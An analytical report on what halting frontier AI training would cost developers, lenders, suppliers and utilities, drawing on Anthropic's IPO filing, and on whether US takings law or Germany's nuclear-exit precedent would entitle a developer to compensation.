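A developer that stops training a model usually still has to pay for the chips. A stop of a few weeks may cost it little if it can use them for something else. If it can't, and the stop lasts so long that the company no longer pays its bills, the losses spread to lenders, suppliers and possibly electricity customers, most of whom had no say in the decision.

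Anthropic's accounts show what stopping would cost and who would lose, because the company had to disclose its main contracts before it went public in November 2026. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to do so, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so outsiders know much less about what it owes.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, put the company's total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That figure comes from the first amendment, filed on November 2; Anthropic amended the filing again on November 10. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expected to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

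By November 10, Anthropic's compute commitments had risen to $900.9 billion, with payments running until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Anthropic could pay the first year's bill out of savings. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). But the payments due before the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic has to grow a great deal to honor contracts it has already signed, and a long halt would make that growth much less likely.

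The contracts differ in how much Anthropic owes if it needs less computing than expected. Most amounts in the table come from Hindustan Times, and the Microsoft figure comes from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Most of the terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), which described a September draft of the prospectus.

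| Supplier | Amount | What Anthropic owes if it uses less |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips and equipment) | About $161 billion | The full rent; neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | The difference between what it spent and the agreed minimum |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | The full rent until early 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
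| Amazon | At least $110 billion | The difference, on terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | The full amount, unless Microsoft breaks the contract |

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for Claude by usage, and most of them can use less at any time. Anthropic warned investors that, because of this mismatch, slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains.

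Anthropic also told investors that delays for safety or security could hurt them, and it disclosed one such delay in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports the company's warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft in which the company said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier.

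Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would have no such models left to sell. Customers would keep using its older models if rivals had nothing much better, so it would not lose 80% of its revenue. But if rivals kept releasing models, many customers would leave. Anthropic would also have to cut its prices, because the research institute Epoch AI puts freely downloadable models only about four months behind the best private ones.

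Investors already accept a risk much like that of a halt. Anthropic warned them that it could not guarantee that any training run would succeed, and that a run can last months, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A run that fails for technical reasons wastes the same chip time as one that a regulator interrupts.

### Six weeks of rent

Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the promised capacity in December 2026, and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes this figure from the prospectus. Six weeks of rent comes to

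12 × $3.1 billion × 6/52 ≈ $4.3 billion

It is tempting to call this the price of Anthropic's six-week delay. But Anthropic owes SpaceX the $4.3 billion whether or not it trains anything, so the rent cannot be what the delay costs. The cost to the company is

*T* − *S*

where *T* is what six weeks of training would have been worth to it, including the extra sales from having the model sooner, and *S* is the value of whatever the chips do instead.

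Suppose the training would have been worth $5 billion. If the chips serve paying customers instead and earn $4.5 billion, the delay costs $0.5 billion. If they run safety experiments worth $3 billion to the company, the delay costs $2 billion. If they stand idle, it costs the full $5 billion. The rent is a reasonable minimum estimate of the loss only when the chips stand idle. A company would not normally pay $4.3 billion for chips unless it expected to get at least that much out of them.

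The chips were unlikely to stand idle in late 2026. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than Anthropic's computers could supply, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual price. During such a shortage, chips freed from training can replace some of the extra capacity, and a pause might even save money for a few weeks. The $4.3 billion figure is also based on every SpaceX chip training the delayed model, which is unlikely because Anthropic needs chips to serve customers.

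Safety research probably could not use so many chips at short notice. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Moving all the research computing power to safety would increase the amount available for safety work roughly sixteenfold, and researchers would need time to design experiments worth running at that scale.

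The rent becomes a loss when the chips have no other useful work. This could happen if the government stopped people from using models as well as training them, or if customers lost interest in older models. A halt that covered every developer could have the same effect. They would all have spare chips at once, so the price of computing would fall and none could easily rent its chips out.

If a halt lasted many months, Anthropic could leave the SpaceX deal. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) explains that the first fixed period ends in January 2027 and the second in March, and that the $120.5 billion is a ceiling. If Anthropic decided in December 2026 to leave as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion (seven months at $3.1 billion a month). It has no such exit from its contracts with Google and Amazon, which require minimum payments into the 2030s.

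### From shareholders to lenders

Shareholders lose first, because a company has to pay its lenders and suppliers before it pays its owners. Anthropic's new public shareholders bear this risk without much control over it. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could keep a halt in place even if every other shareholder wanted to end it.

If losses used up the shareholders' stake, lenders would lose money next. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) summarizes a Fortune report on a $63 billion October deal. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the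 sale brings in less than 72.5% of the amount still outstanding.

For example, suppose Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding, and Broadcom's guarantee ensured that the financiers recovered at least $43.5 billion. If the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the financiers would lose $16.5 billion. If it sold for $50 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the financiers would lose $10 billion. The financiers therefore bear losses up to 27.5% of the debt, and Broadcom bears anything beyond that.

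This arrangement works well if only Anthropic gets into trouble, since other developers would want the equipment. But in a general halt, many companies would be selling chips at once, and Broadcom would have to pay the most just as its own sales collapsed. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA also warns that the chips Broadcom makes for Google are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

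A second deal could pass some of the loss back to Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills by giving Broadcom convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 15% below the market price. A halt that cut revenue could therefore raise Anthropic's interest payments and reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company.

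Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School notes that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. In late November 2026, the Bank of England expressed a similar worry that stress in one part of the AI financing network would spread to others. According to Reuters, it warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". "Circular" describes cases like Anthropic's, where suppliers invest in a customer that then buys from them.

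The Bank was concerned about AI companies failing to deliver the profits investors expect, but a long halt would affect lenders in much the same way. The International Monetary Fund, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, fears a "triple whammy" in which share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay and customers don't pay what they promised. Google and Amazon could suffer in several of these ways at once, because they own Anthropic shares, supply its computing power and resell its models.

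None of this is likely after a pause of a few weeks, because Anthropic has enough savings to keep paying its bills and the deals above matter only if it runs short of money. The danger grows with the length of the halt and the number of developers it covers, so a worldwide ban on training would carry far greater financial risk than a 45-day order against one company.

### Suppliers, workers and customers

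Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who calls the infrastructure companies the "biggest guaranteed winners", but notes that they still have to pay to build the capacity. SpaceX is the most exposed because Anthropic can leave easily. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

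SpaceX could probably find another tenant if Anthropic alone stopped. In June, Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month for access to 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). SpaceX's finance chief said in October that new capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. If a halt mainly moves chips from one developer to another, the suppliers lose little, and the public may also gain little if the new tenant does equally dangerous work with them.

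Anthropic could not save much by cutting jobs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's workforce at about 5,300 in September. Even if each employee cost $1 million a year, dismissing all of them would save $5.3 billion, less than a tenth of the $70.7 billion due to suppliers and landlords over the same period. In a long halt, electricians and builders on unfinished data centers might lose work first, because a developer with too much capacity already has a reason to delay the next site.

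Customers lost a product overnight when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, but a pause in training leaves existing models running. It hurts the customers who planned around a model that doesn't exist yet. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Gets a Push From Anthropic and OpenAI* advises small companies to list every promise to their own customers that depends on a future model. This is sensible even without a halt, since training runs fail and release dates slip.

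Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers it ought to cut off. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion of about $33 billion, came from people and firms it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. Stricter filters and faster investigations would cost Anthropic some of this money, but it would be hard to call that a loss to society.

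People outside the industry can also lose if a developer does not stop. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than the entire insurance industry can cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims would then depend on whatever money the company had left, while it also owed its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What two market reactions measured

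Share prices moved in opposite directions after Amodei's two essays on slowing down. The essays were a rough test of using share prices to estimate the cost of a halt, which looks convenient because investors lose money if they guess wrong.

The first essay appeared on a weekend in September, and AI stocks fell the following Monday. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns 13% of OpenAI, dropped 13.2% during the day and closed down 10.7%, according to Under30CEO. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on makers of memory chips, lost about 3%. The second essay came with an actual delay on November 30, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

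The September fall in SoftBank's share price does not show how much a halt would cost, because it also depends on how likely investors thought a halt was. A 10.7% drop is consistent with either a one-in-five chance of losing slightly more than half of the company's value or a certain loss of about a tenth. Amodei had also warned that autonomous bots might take over the internet within six to twelve months, so some investors may have sold because they were alarmed about AI itself or expected strict new laws.

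A slowdown might not reduce spending. Finance.ua's *Акції компаній, пов'язаних з ШІ, впали після закликів сповільнити розвиток технології* (2026) reports that Jim Reid, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, thought companies would find it hard to cut investment while their rivals kept going. He thought the debate might instead lead companies to put a larger share of their spending into safety and monitoring.

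The November rise is even harder to interpret. Anthropic had sought a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for its stock market debut, and 15.9% of that is roughly $240 billion, more than 50 times six weeks of SpaceX rent. A six-week delay seems unlikely to have added that much to the company's value. Investors already knew from the prospectus that Anthropic was willing to delay training for security reasons, so the announcement was only partly news. They may have liked the idea of laws that restrain its rivals, or reacted to something else that day.

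The stock was also less than two weeks old and very volatile. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reports that it lost more than a tenth of its value on its second day of trading, during a wider sell-off in AI shares, although nobody had halted anything. A careful study would at least compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the same days, but two events would still be too few to isolate the effect of a delay.

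Better share-price data would still leave out most of what a regulator needs to know, because share prices reflect the business a company loses to rivals but not how a halt affects the public.

### Idle data centers and power lines

When a data center stands empty, its owner, the owner's bank and the local power company may all still be owed money. Anthropic increasingly leases chips directly and houses them in buildings that other companies run for it, so one firm may be left with unwanted chips and another with an unwanted building. The building is usually easier to reuse than the chips, because its strong power supply and cooling suit other kinds of computing.

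A regulated utility builds the power lines and substations that a new data center needs, then recovers the cost through its customers' bills over several decades. If the data center closes early and no new customer takes its place, the utility still has most of that cost to recover. Regulators usually let it charge the remaining customers if the investment was reasonable when it was made.

#### Minimum payments and exit fees

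Some states now require data centers to commit to payments before the utility builds the infrastructure to serve them. The best-known case involves AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing area around Columbus. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms for new data centers above 25 megawatts, enough power for a small city. Each month, these customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserved, even if they use much less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years while the site builds up to full power. Customers must also show that they can afford these payments, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel the project or cannot meet their obligations.

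The terms quickly discouraged companies that were not serious. AEP Ohio had received requests for about 30 gigawatts of new data center capacity, and that figure fell to about 13 gigawatts after the terms took effect. A utility that had built for all 30 would have left its other customers with a large bill even if no government had halted AI development.

Such terms protect other customers well during a short halt, because the owner of an idle data center would still owe nearly the same minimum. They offer less protection if the site closes permanently. Suppose a line costs $10 million a year for 40 years, or $400 million in total. A data center that pays 85% of the annual cost for 12 years contributes $102 million. Other customers must cover the remaining $298 million unless a new customer takes over the capacity.

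A minimum payment also protects the utility only if the company that owes it can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and if that company goes bankrupt with no other assets, the utility becomes one of many creditors. A deposit or a guarantee from a stronger parent company reduces this risk. Mowshowitz notes that rating agencies grade Anthropic's bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade, so a careful utility would probably ask the company for more than a promise to pay.

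Other ratepayers are still exposed to costs that these tariffs do not cover. AEP Ohio owns power lines, but the power comes from a regional market run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it uses demand forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year beginning in June 2025. Households pay part of that through their bills, and they would not automatically get it back if some of the expected data centers never switched on.

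#### Paying to clear the site

Some counties and townships require a decommissioning bond before they allow a data center, as many already do for wind and solar farms. The owner estimates the cost of removing the buildings, generators and fuel tanks, then buys a bond from an insurer or gets a bank's promise to pay that amount. If the owner abandons the site, the local government uses the money to clear it.

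Officials need to review the estimate every few years as prices rise, preferably while the owner is still solvent. Anthropic, for example, has a 20-year lease on a large data center campus in Kentucky. If costs rose 3% a year, a demolition that costs $10 million today would cost about $18 million when such a lease ended.

A decommissioning bond usually covers only the cleanup. It does not pay for the power line or replace the property tax that a town or school district expected. It may also be useless during a temporary halt, when the owner wants to keep the site and its equipment.

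### The argument over a federal backstop

All these arrangements assume that someone in the private sector can pay. But in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" for the borrowing behind its data centers and chips. A backstop of this kind is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. It lets the borrower raise more money at a lower interest rate because taxpayers have taken on part of the risk.

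The reaction was hostile, and Friar said within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

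OpenAI had, however, already asked for other kinds of help. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. Altman distinguished between strengthening an industry that serves the whole country and rescuing one company. The distinction has some merit, since a transformer factory has other customers. But cheaper equipment and tax credits also make AI projects more profitable at public expense, so the difference is partly one of degree.

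Later in November, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that the country must not go backward. Critics took this as a hint that the government would step in after all. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed OpenAI for details of its finances and asked whether it was seeking government support.

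Sacks's first argument is sound when one company fails because of its own mistakes. Customers move to a rival, and the rival may buy the chips at a discount. The argument does not work for a government order that stops all five developers at once, because none of them could take the others' place. Banks, chip makers and utilities would lose money at the same time, and a government that had promised no bailout would find the promise hard to keep.

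Taxpayers carry some of the risk indirectly. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to AEP, the parent of AEP Ohio, to rebuild power lines in five states. The next month it lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft has contracted to buy for 20 years. Both borrowers have other ways to repay, so a pause in AI training would probably cost the government little on either loan.

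A broad guarantee for AI borrowing would be riskier, and it would give officials a reason to wait for stronger evidence of danger before ordering a halt. A government that had guaranteed, say, $200 billion of data center debt could lose much of that money in a long halt. Officials would face some of this pressure even without a guarantee, since no government wants to cause a banking crisis, but a guarantee would put the loss directly into the federal budget. Lenders who expected the government to repay them would also have less reason to ask whether a developer could survive a halt.

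## Is a developer owed compensation when the law makes it stop?

In the United States, a developer that stops because of a lawful safety order would probably bear its own losses. Its chances of compensation improve if the government takes the model for its own use or breaks an earlier promise. In Germany, the owners of nuclear plants sought roughly €20 billion after the government decided to close the plants early, and it paid them about €2.4 billion. No court in either country appears to have decided whether a government must pay for stopping AI development, so lawyers have to argue from cases about breweries, pesticides and reactors.

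### What counts as a taking

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". A developer that won a takings claim would therefore get money rather than permission to resume work. If the order to stop came from the federal government, the developer would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims. It would have to treat the order as lawful there, because a claim that officials exceeded their powers belongs in a different lawsuit.

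Seizure is the simplest case. When the government takes possession of property, it generally has to compensate the owner, even if it has good reasons and takes very little. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), a New York landlord won such a case over cable equipment that the law made her accept on her roof. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the rule to personal property, namely raisins that growers had to hand over under a federal program to support prices. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* relies on *Loretto* to argue that taking half the stock of the major AI companies would require compensation. It distinguishes such a taking from restrictions on dangerous uses of AI, which are much closer to a halt.

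A rule can also be a taking if the owner keeps the property but can no longer do much with it. In 1922 the Court held that a regulation that "goes too far" counts as a taking. The leading case on rules that remove all economically beneficial use is *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which a man paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a total loss like his requires compensation, without any further weighing of interests, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. It also suggested that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

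For most other rules, courts use a three-factor test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Court considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. The city won, largely because the owner could still run the station profitably. *TakeTok*, a law journal comment on the US ban on TikTok, notes that the Court called this an "essentially ad hoc" inquiry, so its results are hard to predict.

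Whether a developer is owed compensation depends a lot on what the court compares the loss with. Suppose a developer has to abandon a model worth $10 billion, and all its models together are worth $100 billion. The developer has lost the whole property if the court treats the model as a separate piece of property, but only 10% if the court treats all the models as one asset. A *Penn Central* claim over a 10% loss would probably fail. In *Penn Central*, the Court measured the loss against the whole property, which favors the government. A developer could reply that each model is a separate file sold under its own name, though this argument is less convincing when several models share a base model.

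### Breweries, cedar trees and gold mines

The government's best precedents for refusing compensation concern dangerous property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when Kansas banned making and selling alcohol. The Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it validly prohibits a use that harms health, morals or safety. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars infected with a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The owners could keep the wood but got nothing for the value of the standing trees, and the Court upheld the order.

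Courts are also reluctant to make the government pay for emergency measures in wartime. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court held that the government owed nothing for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. During the same war, the government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for copper and other essential work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. Of all these cases, the gold mine case is the closest to a halt in AI training, since the owners kept their property and lost only the use of it for a few years. But the Court stressed the demands of war, which a government could not cite when stopping an AI project in peacetime.

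*Lucas* and *Horne* limit these precedents. A state cannot avoid paying for a total loss of land value just by calling the use harmful (*Lucas*), or for goods it takes possession of just because they are not land (*Horne*). It is uncertain whether the *Lucas* rule covers anything besides land. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim against Maryland's ban on devices that make guns fire faster, partly because it thought the rule did not apply to personal property. That precedent is unhelpful to a developer, whose weights are also personal property.

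### Are model weights property?

A developer first has to show that it owns something the Takings Clause protects. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why weights probably qualify as trade secrets, meaning valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights. Patents require an invention that the applicant can define precisely, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and know-how. Trade secret law is therefore often the only intellectual property protection available, and a developer loses it by publishing its weights.

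In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data before they could sell a product, and the agency used the data to assess competing products. The Court found that Monsanto could have a claim for data it had submitted while the statute promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the terms, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

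According to Musser, only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication would destroy the secret completely, while the other applied the *Penn Central* factors.

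xAI made a similar argument against California's law on training data summaries, which also survived a free-speech challenge in March 2026. The judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the summaries would reveal any secret, and the company appealed. LawAI adds that a state may sometimes make disclosure a condition of entering its market.

All of this concerns laws that force a company to reveal something, and it does not automatically extend to laws that make it stop. Disclosure lets rivals copy the secret, and the owner cannot make it secret again. A developer that stops using a model can still keep the secret from others and learn from it when designing the next model. *Philip Morris* therefore supports a developer that has to publish its weights much more strongly than one that has to stop using them. The developer could reply that a secret it may never use is worthless,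 which is a reasonable argument against a permanent ban but a poor one against a short suspension.

### Three orders

#### Suspend a training run

A claim for compensation over a temporary suspension would be the developer's weakest. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because land regains its value when a freeze ends. A developer suspended for 45 days keeps its data, its code and the last saved copy of the model, and it can often use the chips for other work.

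The developer would still owe rent on its chips, but that debt comes from its own contracts. In a 1923 case, the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the First World War. A customer that lost a valuable supply contract as a result got no compensation, because the government had taken only the steel, not the contract. The same reasoning would defeat most claims by a developer's suppliers, lenders and customers.

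A long series of renewals would help the developer's claim for compensation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order followed by four 90-day final orders would add up to 405 days. The *Tahoe-Sierra* Court wrote that freezes of more than a year deserve special skepticism, though it declined to make one year a fixed limit.

#### Withdraw a released model

A released model has paying customers, so its developer can show a measurable loss. Anthropic's withdrawal of June 2026 lasted only 19 days, too short to support much of a claim, but a permanent withdrawal would support a more serious one. If the developer were still allowed to use the model internally, it would lose only part of the model's value. Because new models replace old ones within months, the government could also argue that a permanent withdrawal costs the developer less than a year of profit.

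*TakeTok* argues that the government owes no compensation even for a total ban on a foreign-owned app, because such a company should expect national security restrictions. A federal appeals court rejected TikTok's own takings claim in December 2024, partly because the company could sell the app instead of closing it. A developer whose model is too dangerous to use could not normally sell it, so that reason for rejecting the claim would not apply.

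#### Destroy the weights

An owner ordered to destroy its model has the strongest claim because it loses everything, including the chance to use the model later if someone invents an adequate safeguard. But *Miller* suggests a state may order owners to destroy dangerous property without compensating them. The claim would be much stronger if officials first took a copy for the military or their own research. The government would then have acquired the model while depriving its owner of it, which is very close to what happened to the raisin growers in *Horne*.

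A developer that won compensation might still recover less than it spent. Just compensation is normally what a willing buyer would pay, which may differ greatly from what the owner spent. A buyer who knew that a model was unsafe and that regulators would restrict it would pay much less than it cost to train.

| Order | What the developer still has | Its best argument | The government's best answer | Strength of the claim |
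|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a training run | Saved copies, data, code and chips | Repeated renewals have made the halt permanent in practice | The value returns when the halt ends | Weak, but better after a year |
| Withdraw a released model | The weights, and perhaps internal use | The model was earning money | Developers should expect safety rules, and the model would soon have been obsolete | Moderate at best |
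| Destroy the weights | The knowledge needed to train another model | Nothing is left of the property | A state may destroy dangerous property | Strongest, especially if the government keeps a copy |

#### Warnings, licenses and emergencies

A warning weakens a claim for compensation because it changes what an investor can reasonably expect. *Monsanto* gave less protection to companies in industries that had long been the focus of public concern and regulation. AI has not been regulated for long, but a developer that starts a training run in 2027 can hardly claim to be surprised by a safety order, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of delays. Congress could strengthen the warning by passing a law on halts before the next generation of models begins training. Such a law would not be a complete defense, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that people who buy land after a restriction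 takes effect can still challenge the restriction.

A license can state when the regulator may suspend the work, which gives the same warning more precisely. Musser points out that the government can avoid promising secrecy when it asks for information, but that scholars disagree about how far it may make a company give up property rights in return for a license. In *Horne*, the government cited *Monsanto* to argue that growers gave up their raisins in return for access to the market. The Court replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides" and that selling them is not a special privilege. A license condition is therefore safer for the government if it covers only models that pose a serious danger.

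A license can also lead a developer to expect that it may keep operating. If a regulator approves a model for two years and withdraws the approval after two months without new evidence, the developer has a much better case for compensation than if the regulator had never approved the model.

The government's strongest defense against a compensation claim is an emergency. Courts have sometimes excused it from paying when it destroyed property in the face of imminent danger, and Musser adds that states have traditionally had more freedom to limit property rights to protect public health. A well-supported finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" under the FRONTIER Act would make a takings claim harder to win. But this defense weakens with time, and it would be hard to argue that a model kept offline in a vault for a year still poses an emergency.

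Musser's most practical advice is to give companies a way to seek compensation, such as arbitration. The Court accepted such a system in *Monsanto*, but the Massachusetts tobacco law had none. With such a system, a developer that was owed compensation could get it without a court striking down the whole law.

### How Germany paid for its nuclear exit

Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is the best-documented case of a government ending a lawful, privately owned technology. In 2002, after an agreement with the power companies, parliament limited how much more electricity each plant could produce. Companies could transfer unused amounts to newer plants, and the law set no final closing date. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened less than five months after parliament voted for the extension, and it led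 the government to reverse its decision. A law that took effect in August 2011 canceled the extension and set a closing date for every plant, the last at the end of 2022.

#### What the Constitutional Court decided

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court mostly rejected the power companies' complaint that the country had expropriated them. The court explained that expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else, and Germany had acquired nothing. It also rejected the idea that a public license is generally property. But it held that a restriction that falls short of expropriation may still require compensation if it would otherwise be disproportionate.

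According to the summary of *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court treated three kinds of loss differently.

The companies received no compensation for their largest loss, the 12-year extension. Parliament had granted it for political reasons, and the companies had given nothing in return and had not had time to adapt their businesses to it.

The 2002 electricity allowances had better protection because they were part of the compensation for the original decision to end nuclear power. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all of theirs before the new closing dates, while their competitors could. The court noted that parliament could have avoided this problem by staggering the dates differently. It ordered parliament to extend the plants' lives, pay appropriate compensation or find some other solution.

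The companies also had a claim for money they spent on their plants between the vote for the extension and the government's change of course in March 2011, because Parliament had encouraged that spending and then made it worthless. The court accepted that the reasons for closing the plants were extremely important, but it still held the state responsible for the wasted spending.

Parliament's first attempt to pay compensation was a 2018 law that would take effect only once the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that no approval was needed. The Commission sent an informal letter instead. In its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court concluded that the law had never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway.

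#### The emergency shutdown

Before the 2011 law, officials shut the oldest plants for three months under their existing powers. A court in Bonn later found that order unlawful because the state authority had simply followed a decision made by others, and because neither Fukushima nor the plants' age showed a specific danger. But EnBW lost its claim for €261 million because it had obeyed the order without challenging it (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). A lawsuit would have suspended the order and prevented the financial loss.

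*Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (Fischer, 2016) reports that E.ON lost a €382 million claim for the same reason, while RWE had sued within weeks and won a ruling that its shutdown was illegal. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear utilities waive claims*, the power companies then dropped about 20 lawsuits over the shutdown, worth €600 million to €800 million. In return, the government limited their liability for nuclear waste, toward which they paid about €23 billion.

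After Fukushima, parliament could thus pass a new law in response to greater public concern about a risky technology, even though the disaster had revealed no new danger in German plants. Officials acting under the old law needed evidence about the plants they were closing, which Fukushima did not provide. If German courts treated AI the same way, parliament could restrict a training method after an accident abroad, but a regulator using a general power to prevent danger would have to show that a particular developer's model was unsafe. In Germany, a developer that chose to obey and negotiate, as Anthropic did in the United States in June 2026, could also lose its right to damages.

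#### Vattenfall's treaty claim and the settlement

Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so it could also use the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In 2012 it took Germany to arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record from the UN's trade and development body, puts the claim at €4.7 billion. The tribunal observed that the case was about whether owners of nuclear plants should receive compensation for closing them early, not whether Germany should have such plants (ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021)). The two sides settled in March 2021, so the tribunal never decided the question of compensation.

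The Bundesregierung's contract, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), divided the money as follows, in millions of euros.

| Company | For electricity it could not produce | For devalued investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
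| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The companies agreed to end their lawsuits and bring no new ones, and they got no separate interest for the ten years since 2011. Germany valued the lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, based on the profit a typical producer could have made. The companies had asked for about €280 million for the devalued investments and got roughly half. BMU (2021), an environment ministry report to a parliamentary committee, notes that the constitution does not necessarily require full compensation.

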